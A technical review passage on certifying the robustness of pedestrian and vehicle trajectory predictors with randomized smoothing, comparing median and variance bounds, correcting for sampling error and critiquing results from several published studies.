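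The objection is correct, but it affects the width of the certificate more than its validity. If a fixed region contains the smoothed output for every input in the perturbation set, a planner can use that region wherever its centre lies. Any two smoothed outputs inside it differ by at most its full width. However, if the base model's output on the clean input is unusual, the region must be much larger to contain enough of the noisy outputs. It should also be possible to choose the centre from one set of noisy copies and estimate the probability from a fresh set, as Cohen and colleagues do when they choose a candidate class.

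Zhang and Frank compared their method with alpha-smoothing on 100 images of rotated handwritten digits, where the network estimates the angle and the tolerance is 10 degrees. Their method certified a mean L2 radius of 0.210 with the average, variance, gradient and output limits, and 0.090 without the gradient. Alpha-smoothing certified 0.120. For estimating age from photographs with a tolerance of six years, the corresponding radii were 2.152, 1.651 and 0.817, and alpha-smoothing certified nothing for 59 of the 100 faces.

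These comparisons set a "success probability" of 90% for all methods, but for alpha-smoothing this is the probability that an output stays in the region, whereas for the variance and gradient method it is the confidence in the estimates. The comparisons also leave out median smoothing with Chiang and colleagues' quantile bounds, which may be the stronger competitor, judging by the worked example.

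### Sampling error in the median

The median bounds require exact quantiles, but a finite sample gives only estimates. If the outputs for 100 noisy copies are sorted from smallest to largest, the 69th value lies near the 69.15% quantile but falls below it about half the time. A certificate with 99.9% confidence must therefore use a value later in the list.

The $k$-th value is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ outputs fall below the true quantile. Each does so with probability $p=\Phi(R/\sigma)$, so the confidence that the $k$-th value is a valid upper bound is

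$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} .$$

With $n=100$ and $p=0.6915$, the 83rd value gives 99.88% and the 84th gives 99.95%, so the 84th is the first that suffices. The formula printed in Chiang and colleagues' paper runs from 1 to $k$, which would wrongly give the 83rd. In the worked example, the 84th value is about 2.29 metres, so allowing for sampling error nearly doubles the distance from the median to the upper bound, from 15 to 29 centimetres. By symmetry, the lower bound is the 17th value.

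This calculation makes no assumption about the distribution of the outputs, but it limits the radius. With 100 outputs, even the largest is a valid upper bound at 99.9% confidence only if the radius is at most 1.5 sigma, the same limit as for a classifier with a unanimous vote.

### Many coordinates at once

Twelve future positions have 24 coordinates and need 48 bounds, an upper and a lower one for each coordinate. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 4.8%. To keep the total chance of error to 0.1%, the standard correction divides it by 48, which leaves about 0.002% for each bound. This correction is valid even though the errors at successive steps are closely related, and the same noisy copies can be used for all the coordinates.

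The correction loosens the bounds only slightly. For a single coordinate with two bounds, the upper bound moves from the 84th to the 85th of 100 values. For all 48, it moves to the 88th, about 34 centimetres from the median.

The resulting boxes are larger than necessary because the disturbance that pushes a position furthest east is usually not the one that pushes it furthest north. With averages, but not medians, the two coordinates can be bounded together by an ellipse, because the variance bound applies to movement in any direction. If both coordinates have a spread of 0.3 metres and are uncorrelated, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 0.16 metres, while the corners of the corresponding box are 0.23 metres from its centre.

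### What justifies a variance estimate

The variance bound holds for unbounded outputs if the true variance is finite and known. In practice, software has to estimate the variance from the same kind of sample that can miss rare outputs. For the predictor with one absurd output in 10,000, the true standard deviation is about 100 metres. But a sample of 100 copies has zero variance 99% of the time, which produces a certificate that the average cannot move. Even with 10,000 copies, there is a 37% chance of missing the absurd output.

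More copies don't solve the problem in principle, because a sample of any size could miss an even rarer and larger output. The median avoids the problem because its bounds depend only on how many outputs fall on each side of a value, not on how extreme those outputs are.

Zhang and Frank calculate their confidence intervals as if the estimates were normally distributed. This becomes accurate as the sample grows if the outputs have a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power of their deviations), but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee validity for a finite sample. In their digit experiments, they also use the sample average without allowing for error. They argue that the approximation is accurate with 10,000 copies, and in a test on one image, the certified radius with that many copies was within 5% of its large-sample value.

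They also attacked 100 of their certified predictions. For two, the attack found a harmful change shorter than the certified radius, in one case only 39% of the radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error, which is consistent with the 95% confidence level they used. But an attack finds only some of the false certificates, so the true number could be higher.

A strict guarantee is possible when the outputs have known limits. Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 that, for $n$ independent outputs between $l$ and $u$, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample's by more than $(u-l)\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/(n-1)}$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Clamping a trajectory predictor's outputs lets us apply this result, but the bound then depends again on the width of the range.

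The table shows typical distances, in metres, from the smoothed output to a bound in the worked example. The second column is for a single median bound, and the third allows for all 48 bounds. The variance columns are for one coordinate and leave out the error in the average. The overall confidence is 99.9% throughout.

| Noisy copies | Median, one bound | Median, 48 bounds | Variance, normal approximation | Variance, strict, outputs within ±10 m |
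|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 4.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| No sampling error | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With 100 noisy copies, the variance bound appears a third narrower than the median bound, but only under the normal approximation, which a few extreme outputs can invalidate. Under a strict guarantee, the median bound is narrower at every sample size in the table and needs no limits on the outputs, so it is the safer default for predicted positions. The variance and gradient method becomes more attractive when the model's design keeps its outputs within a narrow range and running many noisy copies is practical.

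## Certifying a pedestrian trajectory predictor

At the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025, Bahari and colleagues presented what appears to be the first certified trajectory predictor. They smoothed with both averages and medians, got much narrower bounds from the medians, and used medians for their main results. The certificate covers changes to one pedestrian's observed track with an L2 length of up to 0.1 metres.

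The tests covered four predictors: three neural networks (D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion) and Social-Force, which calculates motion from fixed rules, including rules for avoiding collisions. The recordings come from Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines several sets of pedestrian tracks. According to *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, it consists largely of scenes in which people interact.

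### From one track to twelve boxes

Suppose a pedestrian walks in a straight line at half a metre per step. With a sigma of 0.08 metres, the smallest in the study, the smoothed predictor processes her track as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of her nine observed positions, and add independent Gaussian noise to all 18 coordinates of each copy.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a small network that removes part of the noise.
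3. Run the predictor on each denoised copy. Every run returns 12 future positions, which gives 100 values for each of 24 coordinates.
4. Take the median of each coordinate. The 24 medians form the smoothed prediction.
5. Sort the 100 values for each coordinate and read off the 10.6% and 89.4% quantiles, which are the bounds for a radius of 0.1 metres at this sigma. Together, the bounds on the two coordinates of a future position form a box.

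The certificate applies to the denoiser and the predictor together, so replacing either one changes the smoothed model and its boxes. It covers errors in the neighbours' tracks only if the software adds noise to those tracks too.

The medians of different coordinates can come from different copies, so the smoothed path may be one that no single run predicted. This hardly matters if all the outputs form one cluster. The result also depends on the orientation of the coordinate axes. EqMotion is designed so that rotating the scene rotates the prediction by the same angle, but coordinate-wise medians don't preserve this property. Two cars that use different axes for the same scene can therefore get slightly different predictions and boxes.

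### The denoiser

A sigma of 0.08 metres changes the length of the pedestrian's last step by about 11 centimetres. At 0.4 metres, the largest sigma in the study, the change is about 57 centimetres. That is more than the step itself, so some copies will show her walking backwards.

To remove some of this noise, Bahari and colleagues trained a denoiser, a network with four convolutional layers and two linear ones. They used the diffusion method, adding noise to recorded tracks over many small steps and training the network to estimate the total noise added. To denoise the copies, the software calculates from sigma which step matches their noise level, then removes the noise one step at a time from there. Training the denoiser doesn't involve a predictor, so the same denoiser works with all four predictors.

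The table shows how much noise, in metres, remains after each denoiser.

| Input noise | Diffusion | Wiener filter | Moving average | Fourth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Bahari and colleagues measure the size of the final box by half its diagonal,

$$\text{FBD} = \tfrac12\sqrt{(u_x-l_x)^2+(u_y-l_y)^2},$$

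where FBD stands for final bound half-diameter. At a final displacement error (FDE) of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced EqMotion's FBD from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. At an FDE of 1.4 metres, it reduced the FBD from 0.80 to 0.57.

It isn't clear that the results depend on diffusion. In their first preprint, from March 2024, Bahari and colleagues used the Wiener filter, a statistical method from the 1940s, and reported exactly the same FBDs as in the published table. Either the two denoisers give the same bounds to the centimetre, or the published table still shows the Wiener filter's results. An engineer could reasonably try the Wiener filter first, since it doesn't require training a network.

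### Accuracy and certified error

The certified FDE is the distance from the true final position $p_{12}$ to the farthest point of the final box $B$:

$$\text{Certified FDE} = \max_{q\in B}\lVert q-p_{12}\rVert .$$

Bahari and colleagues report its average over the test set. This is an average of worst cases, so the value for an individual pedestrian can be much higher. Distances in the table are in metres, and the collision rates are for the smoothed models.

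| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Collision rate | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing increases EqMotion's prediction error by only 2 centimetres. It reduces the accuracy of object detectors far more. When Chiang and colleagues smoothed the detector YOLOv3 with medians, its average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 49% to 32%.

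D-Pool has the lowest certified FDE even though EqMotion is more accurate, so Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most robust. But this ranking depends on the noise level, sigma. If the boxes are roughly centred on the predictions, the certified FDE is at most about the ordinary FDE plus the FBD. In a separate table, EqMotion has an FDE of 1.13 metres and an FBD of 0.99, which add up to 2.12, close to its certified 2.07. With more noise, its FDE is 1.2 and its FBD is 0.78, so its certified FDE should be at most about 1.98, which would make it better than D-Pool on both accuracy and certified error.

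D-Pool might also do better at another sigma, so a fair comparison would use each predictor's lowest certified FDE. The two versions of the paper differ on D-Pool's bounds. In the preprint, D-Pool has an FBD of 1.1 metres and EqMotion has 0.77 when both have an FDE of 1.21. According to the published text, D-Pool has the smaller bounds whenever the FDE is below 1.25.

Chiang and colleagues' detectors are better evidence for the general conclusion. Mask R-CNN was more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but its certified average precision was 1.7%, compared with 4.2% for YOLOv3.

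A larger sigma makes the boxes smaller and the predictions worse. As EqMotion's FDE rises from 1.13 to 1.4 metres, its FBD falls from 0.99 to 0.57. Some of this gain is worthless, because strong noise hides the pedestrian's movement and makes the output depend less on her track. In the extreme case, the smoothed model would behave like the program that returns the same coordinates for everyone and has perfect bounds.

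Disturbing every pedestrian's track instead of one raises EqMotion's FBD from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same FDE, so the final box is about 50% larger in area.

One EqMotion prediction takes 0.07 seconds on a desktop graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX 3090), and a smoothed prediction takes 0.10 seconds. The increase is small because the card processes the 100 copies in parallel. New positions arrive every 0.4 seconds, so the smoothed model can keep up on this hardware. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during one smoothed prediction.

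### Why the certified collision rates are so high

The ordinary collision rate, about 8 to 11% for the smoothed predictors, is the share of predictions that run into another pedestrian's recorded path. The certified rate, 46 to 57%, is the share of cases in which at least one neighbour lies inside the certified boxes. In those cases, the certificate can't rule out that a small disturbance would make the model predict a collision, but such a disturbance may not exist.

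An FBD of 0.99 metres corresponds to a square box with sides of 1.4 metres. If two friends walk side by side, 60 centimetres apart, each is inside the other's final box even when both predictions are perfect. A benchmark full of interacting pedestrians probably contains many such pairs. But box size isn't the only factor, since Social-Force has the largest boxes and the lowest certified collision rate, perhaps because its rules steer the predicted paths away from neighbours.

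If the model predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb, a box of this size extends about 70 centimetres into the road. A car can usually leave that much room by slowing down or moving over, but a delivery robot in a crowd would often find no free path if it treated every box as occupied. The boxes for earlier steps are smaller, and the planner receives new boxes several times before the final step, so it can act on the boxes for the earlier steps and treat the later ones as provisional.

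The planner also can't assume that the pedestrian will be inside the box. EqMotion's average FDE of 1.13 metres is larger than the 0.99 metres from the centre of an average box to its corner, so the true final position probably often lies outside the box.

### What 100 samples can guarantee

Step 5 treats the quantiles of 100 values as exact. The published algorithm has no correction for sampling error, so each bound is too narrow about half the time. The final box has four bounds, and if their errors were independent, all four would be wide enough in only about one box in 16.

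Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC, the earlier verification tool for pedestrian predictors, because it often needs more than 30,000 samples and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. But bounds estimated from random samples are always probabilistic, and with 100 samples the uncertainty is large.

The order-statistic correction for medians would fix this. For a total error of 0.1% across all 48 bounds, the table shows which of the 100 sorted values the upper bound must use, and how much wider the boxes become if the outputs are normally distributed. The last column gives the widening factor for 2,000 copies, the number Chiang and colleagues used per image.

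| Sigma | Exact quantile needed | Corrected choice from 100 values | Widening, 100 copies | Widening, 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 89.4% | 100th | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.16 m | 73.4% | 91st | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.28 m | 64.0% | 84th | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.40 m | 59.9% | 80th | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |

EqMotion's FBD of 0.99 metres apparently comes from the smallest sigma, since its FDE is only 1% above the original model's. The correction would raise the FBD to about 2 metres, give the final box sides of about 2.8 metres, and raise the certified FDE from 2.07 to around 3 metres. For any sigma below 0.079 metres, even the largest of the 100 values would not be a valid bound at this confidence.

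The correction also removes most of the benefit of a larger sigma. At a sigma of 0.28 metres, the reported FBD is 0.72 metres, but the corrected FBD is also about 2 metres. With only 100 copies, the extra noise would therefore make predictions less accurate while hardly narrowing the valid bounds.

Using more copies solves the problem but takes longer. Processing 100 copies adds 0.03 seconds. If this time grew in proportion to the number of copies, 2,000 copies would add 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the interval between observed positions. The actual increase depends on how many copies the graphics card can process at once.

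On the same subset of Trajnet++, the original EqMotion has an FDE of 1.73 metres under attack, and the smoothed version has a certified FDE of 1.87 metres. Bahari and colleagues argue that the two values are in the same range, but sampling error affects this comparison too. If the corrected boxes were twice as wide, the certified FDE would be roughly 2.6 metres, and the guarantee would look much weaker compared with the FDE under attack.

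The smoothed model may still be much more robust than a corrected bound would show. Bahari and colleagues attacked it too, and in the scene they plot, every prediction stayed inside the boxes. But they don't report the smoothed model's average FDE under attack, so we can't tell how close the certified 1.87 metres is to its real worst case. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector, recall (the share of objects it found) fell by only 1.1%. They took this as a sign that their bounds were quite loose, though they estimated each attack step from only five noisy copies.

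### Smoothing vehicle predictors without certificates

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing with 20 noisy copies as a practical defence for vehicle predictors. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first use of randomized smoothing in trajectory prediction, but Bahari and colleagues had published one nine months earlier.

Their main new idea concerns where to add the noise. For positions 0.1 seconds apart, independent noise of 0.25 metres in each position implies random accelerations of about 60 m/s², which no car can produce. Their alternative adds noise to the controls, meaning acceleration and steering, and calculates the resulting path with a vehicle model. To keep the disturbance about as large as position noise of size $\sigma$, they set the acceleration noise to

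$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of observed positions and $\Delta t$ the time between them. For 12 positions at 0.1-second intervals, a sigma of 0.25 metres becomes about 1 m/s².

The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres at a sigma of 0.25 metres. L-GAP contains left turns from a driving simulator, and rounD contains recordings from German roundabouts. Each attack limit is the largest permitted shift of an observed position.

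| Data and predictor | Noise added to | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 m | Attack limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | nothing | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| | controls | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.56 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | nothing | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | positions | 1.42 | 1.62 | 2.72 |
| | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
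| | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | controls | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| rounD, ADAPT | nothing | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

For ADAPT, adding noise to the controls lowers the error under attack on both datasets and slightly improves accuracy on unaltered tracks. For Trajectron++ on L-GAP, the best result in the table is a 2 to 4% improvement under attack, which is too small to matter much.

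On the roundabouts, training Trajectron++ on noisy controls reduced its error under the smallest attack by a factor of ten. But every form of smoothing made it less accurate on unaltered tracks. Training with position noise gave the lowest clean error of the smoothed versions, 0.30 metres, which is 2.6 times the original 0.12. Position noise also nearly tripled ADAPT's clean error on the roundabouts.

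Schumann and colleagues say in their abstract that smoothing improves robustness without compromising accuracy on unaltered data. That holds for ADAPT with the right kind of noise, but not for Trajectron++ on the roundabouts. The wrong noise can increase the error under attack. Adding control noise equivalent to a sigma of 1 metre, without retraining, raised Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack on rounD from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

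The attacks may also have been too weak. With position noise of 1 metre on L-GAP, ADAPT's error was 6.58 metres without an attack but 5.72 metres under the largest attack. An attack that maximised the smoothed model's error should not reduce it. The random noise may have interfered with the attack's search, as it did in the evaluations of several broken image defences, so a better attack might reverse some of the reported gains.

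Twenty noisy copies would be too few for a useful certificate. Even with medians instead of averages and a single bound at 99.9% confidence, a sigma of 0.25 metres would give a certified radius of at most 0.14 metres for the whole track, but the smallest attack in the study can move every observed position by 0.25 metres.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same six researchers, adds certificates. It uses fresh noisy copies and exact binomial confidence bounds, the correction missing from the pedestrian study. On L-GAP, it adds the noise to acceleration and curvature, so its radius limits changes to the controls instead of the positions. Like limits based on drivable attacks, this suits attacks by a hostile driver but not tracking error.

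## Certifying predictors that return several possible futures

A pedestrian at a kerb may cross or wait, and a good predictor allows for both. Certified bounds on a single position are poorly suited to this because they can be so wide that they span both futures, or they can leave one out.

Suppose sigma is 0.2 metres and the certificate must cover changes of up to 0.1 metres. The median must then stay between the 30.9% and 69.1% quantiles of the outputs. On each noisy copy of the pedestrian's track, the base model predicts that in 4.8 seconds she will be either at the kerb or 4 metres into the road. If 60% of the noisy runs predict crossing, the median is 4 metres, but the lower quantile falls among the runs that predict waiting, so the box stretches from 0 to 4 metres. The box correctly covers both futures, but it also includes every position in between, where no run places her at that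 moment.

If more than 69.1% of the runs agree, both quantiles fall on the same future and the box shrinks to zero width. This is dangerous when the majority predicts that the pedestrian will wait. If 70% of runs keep her at the kerb, the planner receives a zero-width box there and no sign that the other 30% put her in the road. Allowing for sampling error makes this less likely. With 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence for all 48 bounds, the box shrinks to zero width only when at least 88 copies agree.

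With three futures, the coordinate-wise median can be a path that nobody would take. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the corner of a junction between two roads, each 6 metres wide. A third of the runs predict that she will wait, a third that she will cross the road ahead, and a third that she will cross the road to her right. Her final positions, in metres, are (0, 0), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the median is (0, 0), which means she waits. If the car's axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same positions become (0, 0), (4.2, 4.2) and (4.2, −4.2), and the median becomes (4.2, 0), which is the middle of the junction.

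### Separate boxes for each future

One version of EqMotion returns 20 numbered futures for the same track, which Bahari and colleagues treat as 20 separate predictions. For each number, the software collects that future from all the noisy copies of the track, then calculates the medians and bounds. If future 1 is always "cross" and future 2 is always "wait", the bounds for the pedestrian at the kerb form two small boxes instead of one that spans half the road.

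The score is the lowest certified final displacement error (FDE) among the predicted futures. It averaged 1.38 metres, compared with 2.07 for the version with a single prediction. The final boxes were also smaller, at 0.64 metres from centre to corner instead of 0.99, because each future concentrates on one behaviour.

The ordinary FDE was 0.39 metres, so the certified FDE could be at most about 1.03 metres if the boxes were roughly centred on the predictions. The reported value is 1.38 metres. Either the boxes are far off-centre or the two FDE values were calculated from different predicted futures.

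Scoring only the best of 20 predictions also makes any predictor look better than it is. Suppose a program ignores how the pedestrian has been moving and always returns the same pattern of 20 points, spread over a 12-by-12-metre square around her latest position. If true final positions were spread evenly over that square, the nearest point would be 1.04 metres away on average. The points shift only as much as her latest position does, so the average certified FDE would stay below 1.2 metres, and the program would beat the certified EqMotion on this score. A vehicle can't pick the best of the 20 predictions, because it would need to know the true final position.

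The boxes don't depend on the true path, but they are useful only if each numbered future means the same thing across noisy copies. If future 1 means "cross" on 60% of the copies and "wait" on the rest, its box again covers both. The certificate is still valid but is of little use to the planner. Predictors that draw their futures at random have no stable numbering.

Averaging makes this problem worse. The smoothing formula of Schumann and colleagues averages each numbered future over 20 noisy copies, although they describe the futures as independent random draws. In the cross-or-wait example, if the pedestrian crosses in 60% of the base model's futures, nearly every smoothed future would end with her between 1.5 and 3.3 metres into the road, where none of the base model's futures end.

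Certifying twenty futures can also require more noisy copies. Certification now involves 960 bounds instead of 48, so each must have a much smaller chance of error. At a sigma of 0.2 metres, the upper bound moves only from the 88th to the 90th of 100 sorted values. At 0.08 metres, the smallest sigma in the study, even the largest of 100 values is no longer a valid bound at 99.9% confidence, so the software needs at least 124 copies.

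### Certifying the distance from the true path

TrajRS, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, doesn't need numbered futures. It turns the certificate into a pass-or-fail test against the true path $Y_{\text{true}}$. For a distance $D$ between paths and a safety distance $s$, a noisy copy passes the test for the "optimal prediction" if at least one of the model's futures is close enough to the true path, and the test for "all possible predictions" if every future is. With $f(X+\eta)$ for the futures on a noisy copy, the two pass rates are

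$$p_{\text{best}}=P\Big(\min_{Y\in f(X+\eta)} D(Y,Y_{\text{true}})\le s\Big),\qquad p_{\text{all}}=P\Big(\max_{Y\in f(X+\eta)} D(Y,Y_{\text{true}})\le s\Big).$$

The classifier theorem then applies with "pass" and "fail" as the two classes. If $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the pass rate and exceeds one half, then at least half of the noisy copies still pass after any change to the tracks no longer than

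$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The certificate covers this verdict, not the path the algorithm returns. To choose that path, the software pools the futures from all the noisy copies and picks a medoid, the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. A medoid is always a path the model predicted, so it can't end in the middle of the junction. For the "optimal" version, the software sorts the futures into $k$ groups and returns the group medoid closest to the true path. It checks that this path lies within the safety distance for the observed tracks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the path returned after a disturbance.

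Zhang and colleagues tested the "optimal" version on 500 randomly chosen samples from two public collections of pedestrian recordings. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each sample and measured distance by average displacement error (ADE). At radii up to about 3.2 sigma, the largest that 10,000 copies allow, the smoothed predictors passed more often than the original ones could under attack.

This property is weak, though, because the limit was 2 metres in the recordings measured in metres, while the original models' best-of-20 ADE was 0.21 to 0.29 metres. The program with 20 fixed points would also do well. If it returned a straight path to each of its points, one path would have an ADE of at most 1.04 metres for anyone who walks in a straight line at a steady speed to a place inside the square.

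Best-of-20 accuracy held up surprisingly well under noise. With a sigma of 1 metre, Trajectron++'s error fell from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59. A metre is about twice as far as a pedestrian usually walks in the 0.4 seconds between two recorded positions, so noise that large is unlikely to make the path easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues credit the grouping step with removing stray predictions. Another explanation is that strong noise scatters the 200,000 pooled futures, so the 20 medoids are spread over a wider area and one of them is likely to lie near the true path.

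### What "all predictions" means in TrajRS

TrajRS takes "all" futures to mean a stated share, 99% by default, because no finite sample can show that every possible future is safe. It draws 1,000 futures for each noisy copy and accepts the copy if, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the copy's futures lie within the safety distance. This allows at most one of the 1,000 to fall outside that distance. With 1,000 noisy copies, one certificate requires a million predicted futures.

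The table gives the certified radii, in metres, for one pedestrian outside a hotel at a sigma of 0.3 metres.

| Smoothed predictor | Safety distance 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the maximum possible with 1,000 copies. When all 1,000 pass, the lower bound on the pass rate is 99.24%, and $0.3\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9924)$ is 0.73. (That bound implies a two-sided confidence interval. The one-sided interval that the paper describes would give 0.74.) Trajectron++ and MID may therefore differ a lot in robustness without the table showing it. With 10,000 copies, the maximum would be 0.95.

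At the full radius of 0.73 metres, the theorem guarantees only that half of the noisy copies pass. Since a copy can pass with 99% of its futures close to the true path, the guarantee covers about half of all the futures drawn. If the tracks change by at most 0.1 metres in total, the guarantee rises to at least 98% of the copies.

Neither AgentFormer nor MemoNet received a certificate that every predicted future lies within 2 metres of the true path. This doesn't necessarily count against them, because a model that predicts both crossing and waiting must fail this test whenever the two paths are far apart. The certificate is easiest to get for a model whose predictions cover only one possibility. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that predictors designed to return varied futures need a larger safety distance.

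### Fitting a linear model to samples

Smoothing changes the predictor, which may not be an option if a supplier has already approved the original. TrajPAC, the 2023 tool from Zhang and colleagues, examines the original model instead. (Liang Zhang is the first author of both studies.) It works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ altered versions of the tracks at random, with every coordinate uniformly distributed within a distance $r$ of its observed value.
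2. Run the predictor on each version and measure the distance from its output to the true path (for label robustness) or to the original predictions (for pure robustness).
3. Fit a linear formula that estimates this distance from the input coordinates. Choose the coefficients that make the largest error over the samples, $\lambda$, as small as possible.
4. Add $\lambda$ to the highest value of the formula in the perturbation set. If the total is below the safety distance, return "yes".
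5. Otherwise, look for a real violation among the samples and at the point where the formula peaks. Return "no" if there is one and "unknown" if not.

The fourth step takes almost no computation, because the highest value of a linear formula is its value at the observed tracks plus $r$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Every input coordinate adds a coefficient, and every coefficient needs more samples. For $T_p$ past positions and $N$ neighbours, the requirement is

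$$K\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\eta+2T_p(N+1)+1\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false guarantee, and $\epsilon$ is the share of altered tracks that the guarantee may leave out. With eight past positions, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 and an $\eta$ of 0.001, certification takes 4,782 runs for a pedestrian walking alone. Each neighbour adds 3,200 runs, so ten neighbours raise the total to 36,782. TrajPAC limits this growth by first using a batch of samples to find the coordinates that matter most, then refitting only their coefficients.

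The main weakness is that the guarantee excludes a share $\epsilon$ of tracks. With confidence $1-\eta$, the formula is accurate to within $\lambda$ for at least 99% of randomly drawn tracks, but an attacker chooses the track deliberately. For a pedestrian alone, the input has 16 coordinates. If the worst attack shifts each of them in a particular direction, only one random track in 65,536 matches all 16 directions, and 4,782 samples have about a 7% chance of including at least one. The guarantee could therefore exclude every track that resembles the worst attack. A correct smoothing certificate, by contrast, covers every track within the radius.

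This gap did not appear in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues analysed 15 pedestrians in five scenes with a radius of 3 centimetres per coordinate, measuring distances for the closest of 20 sampled futures. Gradient-based attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer found no violation in any case where TrajPAC had returned "yes" or "unknown". TrajPAC also found some violations that the attacks missed. For label robustness, its bounds on the ADE were on average 0.20 to 0.38 metres above the worst sampled value, depending on the predictor.

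The linear formula is useful because random samples can miss the worst case. In one test with a radius of 10 centimetres, MemoNet's worst ADE among the random samples for one pedestrian was 1.14 metres. An adversarial track raised it to 1.19 metres, which was still within TrajPAC's bound of 1.49 metres.

Zhang and colleagues call the tool highly efficient because fitting and checking the formula takes about a second, but drawing the samples takes far longer. Based on the sampling speeds and sample sizes they report, sampling for one case takes about 14 minutes with Trajectron++ and more than 14 hours with MID, even though they used only 7,000 samples for MID.

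Bahari and colleagues object to the number of samples and to the result's dependence on the distribution from which TrajPAC draws its perturbations. The dependence is a serious problem, since tracking errors aren't uniform and attacks aren't random. In the TrajRS paper, Zhang and colleagues say that a linear stand-in gives at best a lower limit on the original model's true radius, while smoothing gives an exact radius for the smoothed model. The difference is smaller in practice, because the smoothed model's radius is also only a lower limit when software estimates the pass rate from samples. TrajPAC's radius isn't even a strict lower limit, because its guarantee leaves out some tracks.

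### Certifying how likely each future is

In August 2026, Figueiredo and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither numbered futures nor the true path. Their software groups the outputs from a first batch of noisy copies into clusters and draws a box around most of each cluster. It assigns every possible output to the nearest box, then uses a fresh batch to estimate the share of outputs that belongs to each cluster. If the true share for a cluster is between $\check p$ and $\hat p$, then after any disturbance no longer than $r$ it is between

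$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\check p)-\frac r\sigma\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p)+\frac r\sigma\right).$$

For the pedestrian whose crossing share is 60%, the limits are 40% and 77%. If that share is estimated from 1,000 noisy copies, the limits widen to about 35% and 81% at 99.9% confidence. A planner can use these limits directly, because no disturbance within the radius can make crossing look unlikely.

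The smoothed predictor averages the outputs within each cluster after trimming the extremes. It then returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the outputs. It therefore predicts either crossing or waiting, never a stop halfway.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the effect with drivers in a simulator, who could turn left in front of an oncoming automated vehicle or wait. The vehicle kept going if the predictor put the probability that the driver would wait above 95%. Both went in 2.5% of 200 cases. The rate was higher with a single trimmed average (16.5%) and with an ordinary average (7.5%), because averaging made the predictor too sure of one outcome. The rate doesn't count unnecessary waiting, so a vehicle that always waited would have scored zero.

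Their theorem also gives a lower limit on the probability that the returned average lies in one of the boxes. This limit can be very low. It is below 30% in the cross-or-wait example with 100 noisy copies, 40% trimmed from each end and boxes that contain 99% of each cluster. The calculation assumes the worst disturbance for each box separately, even though the same disturbance may not be the worst for both. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are conservative and become more so as clusters are added.

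A simpler calculation gives a better bound if the planner only needs to know where the base model's futures fall. The two boxes together contain 99% of the outputs and, by the same formula, still contain at least 96.6% after a 0.1-metre disturbance, ignoring sampling error.

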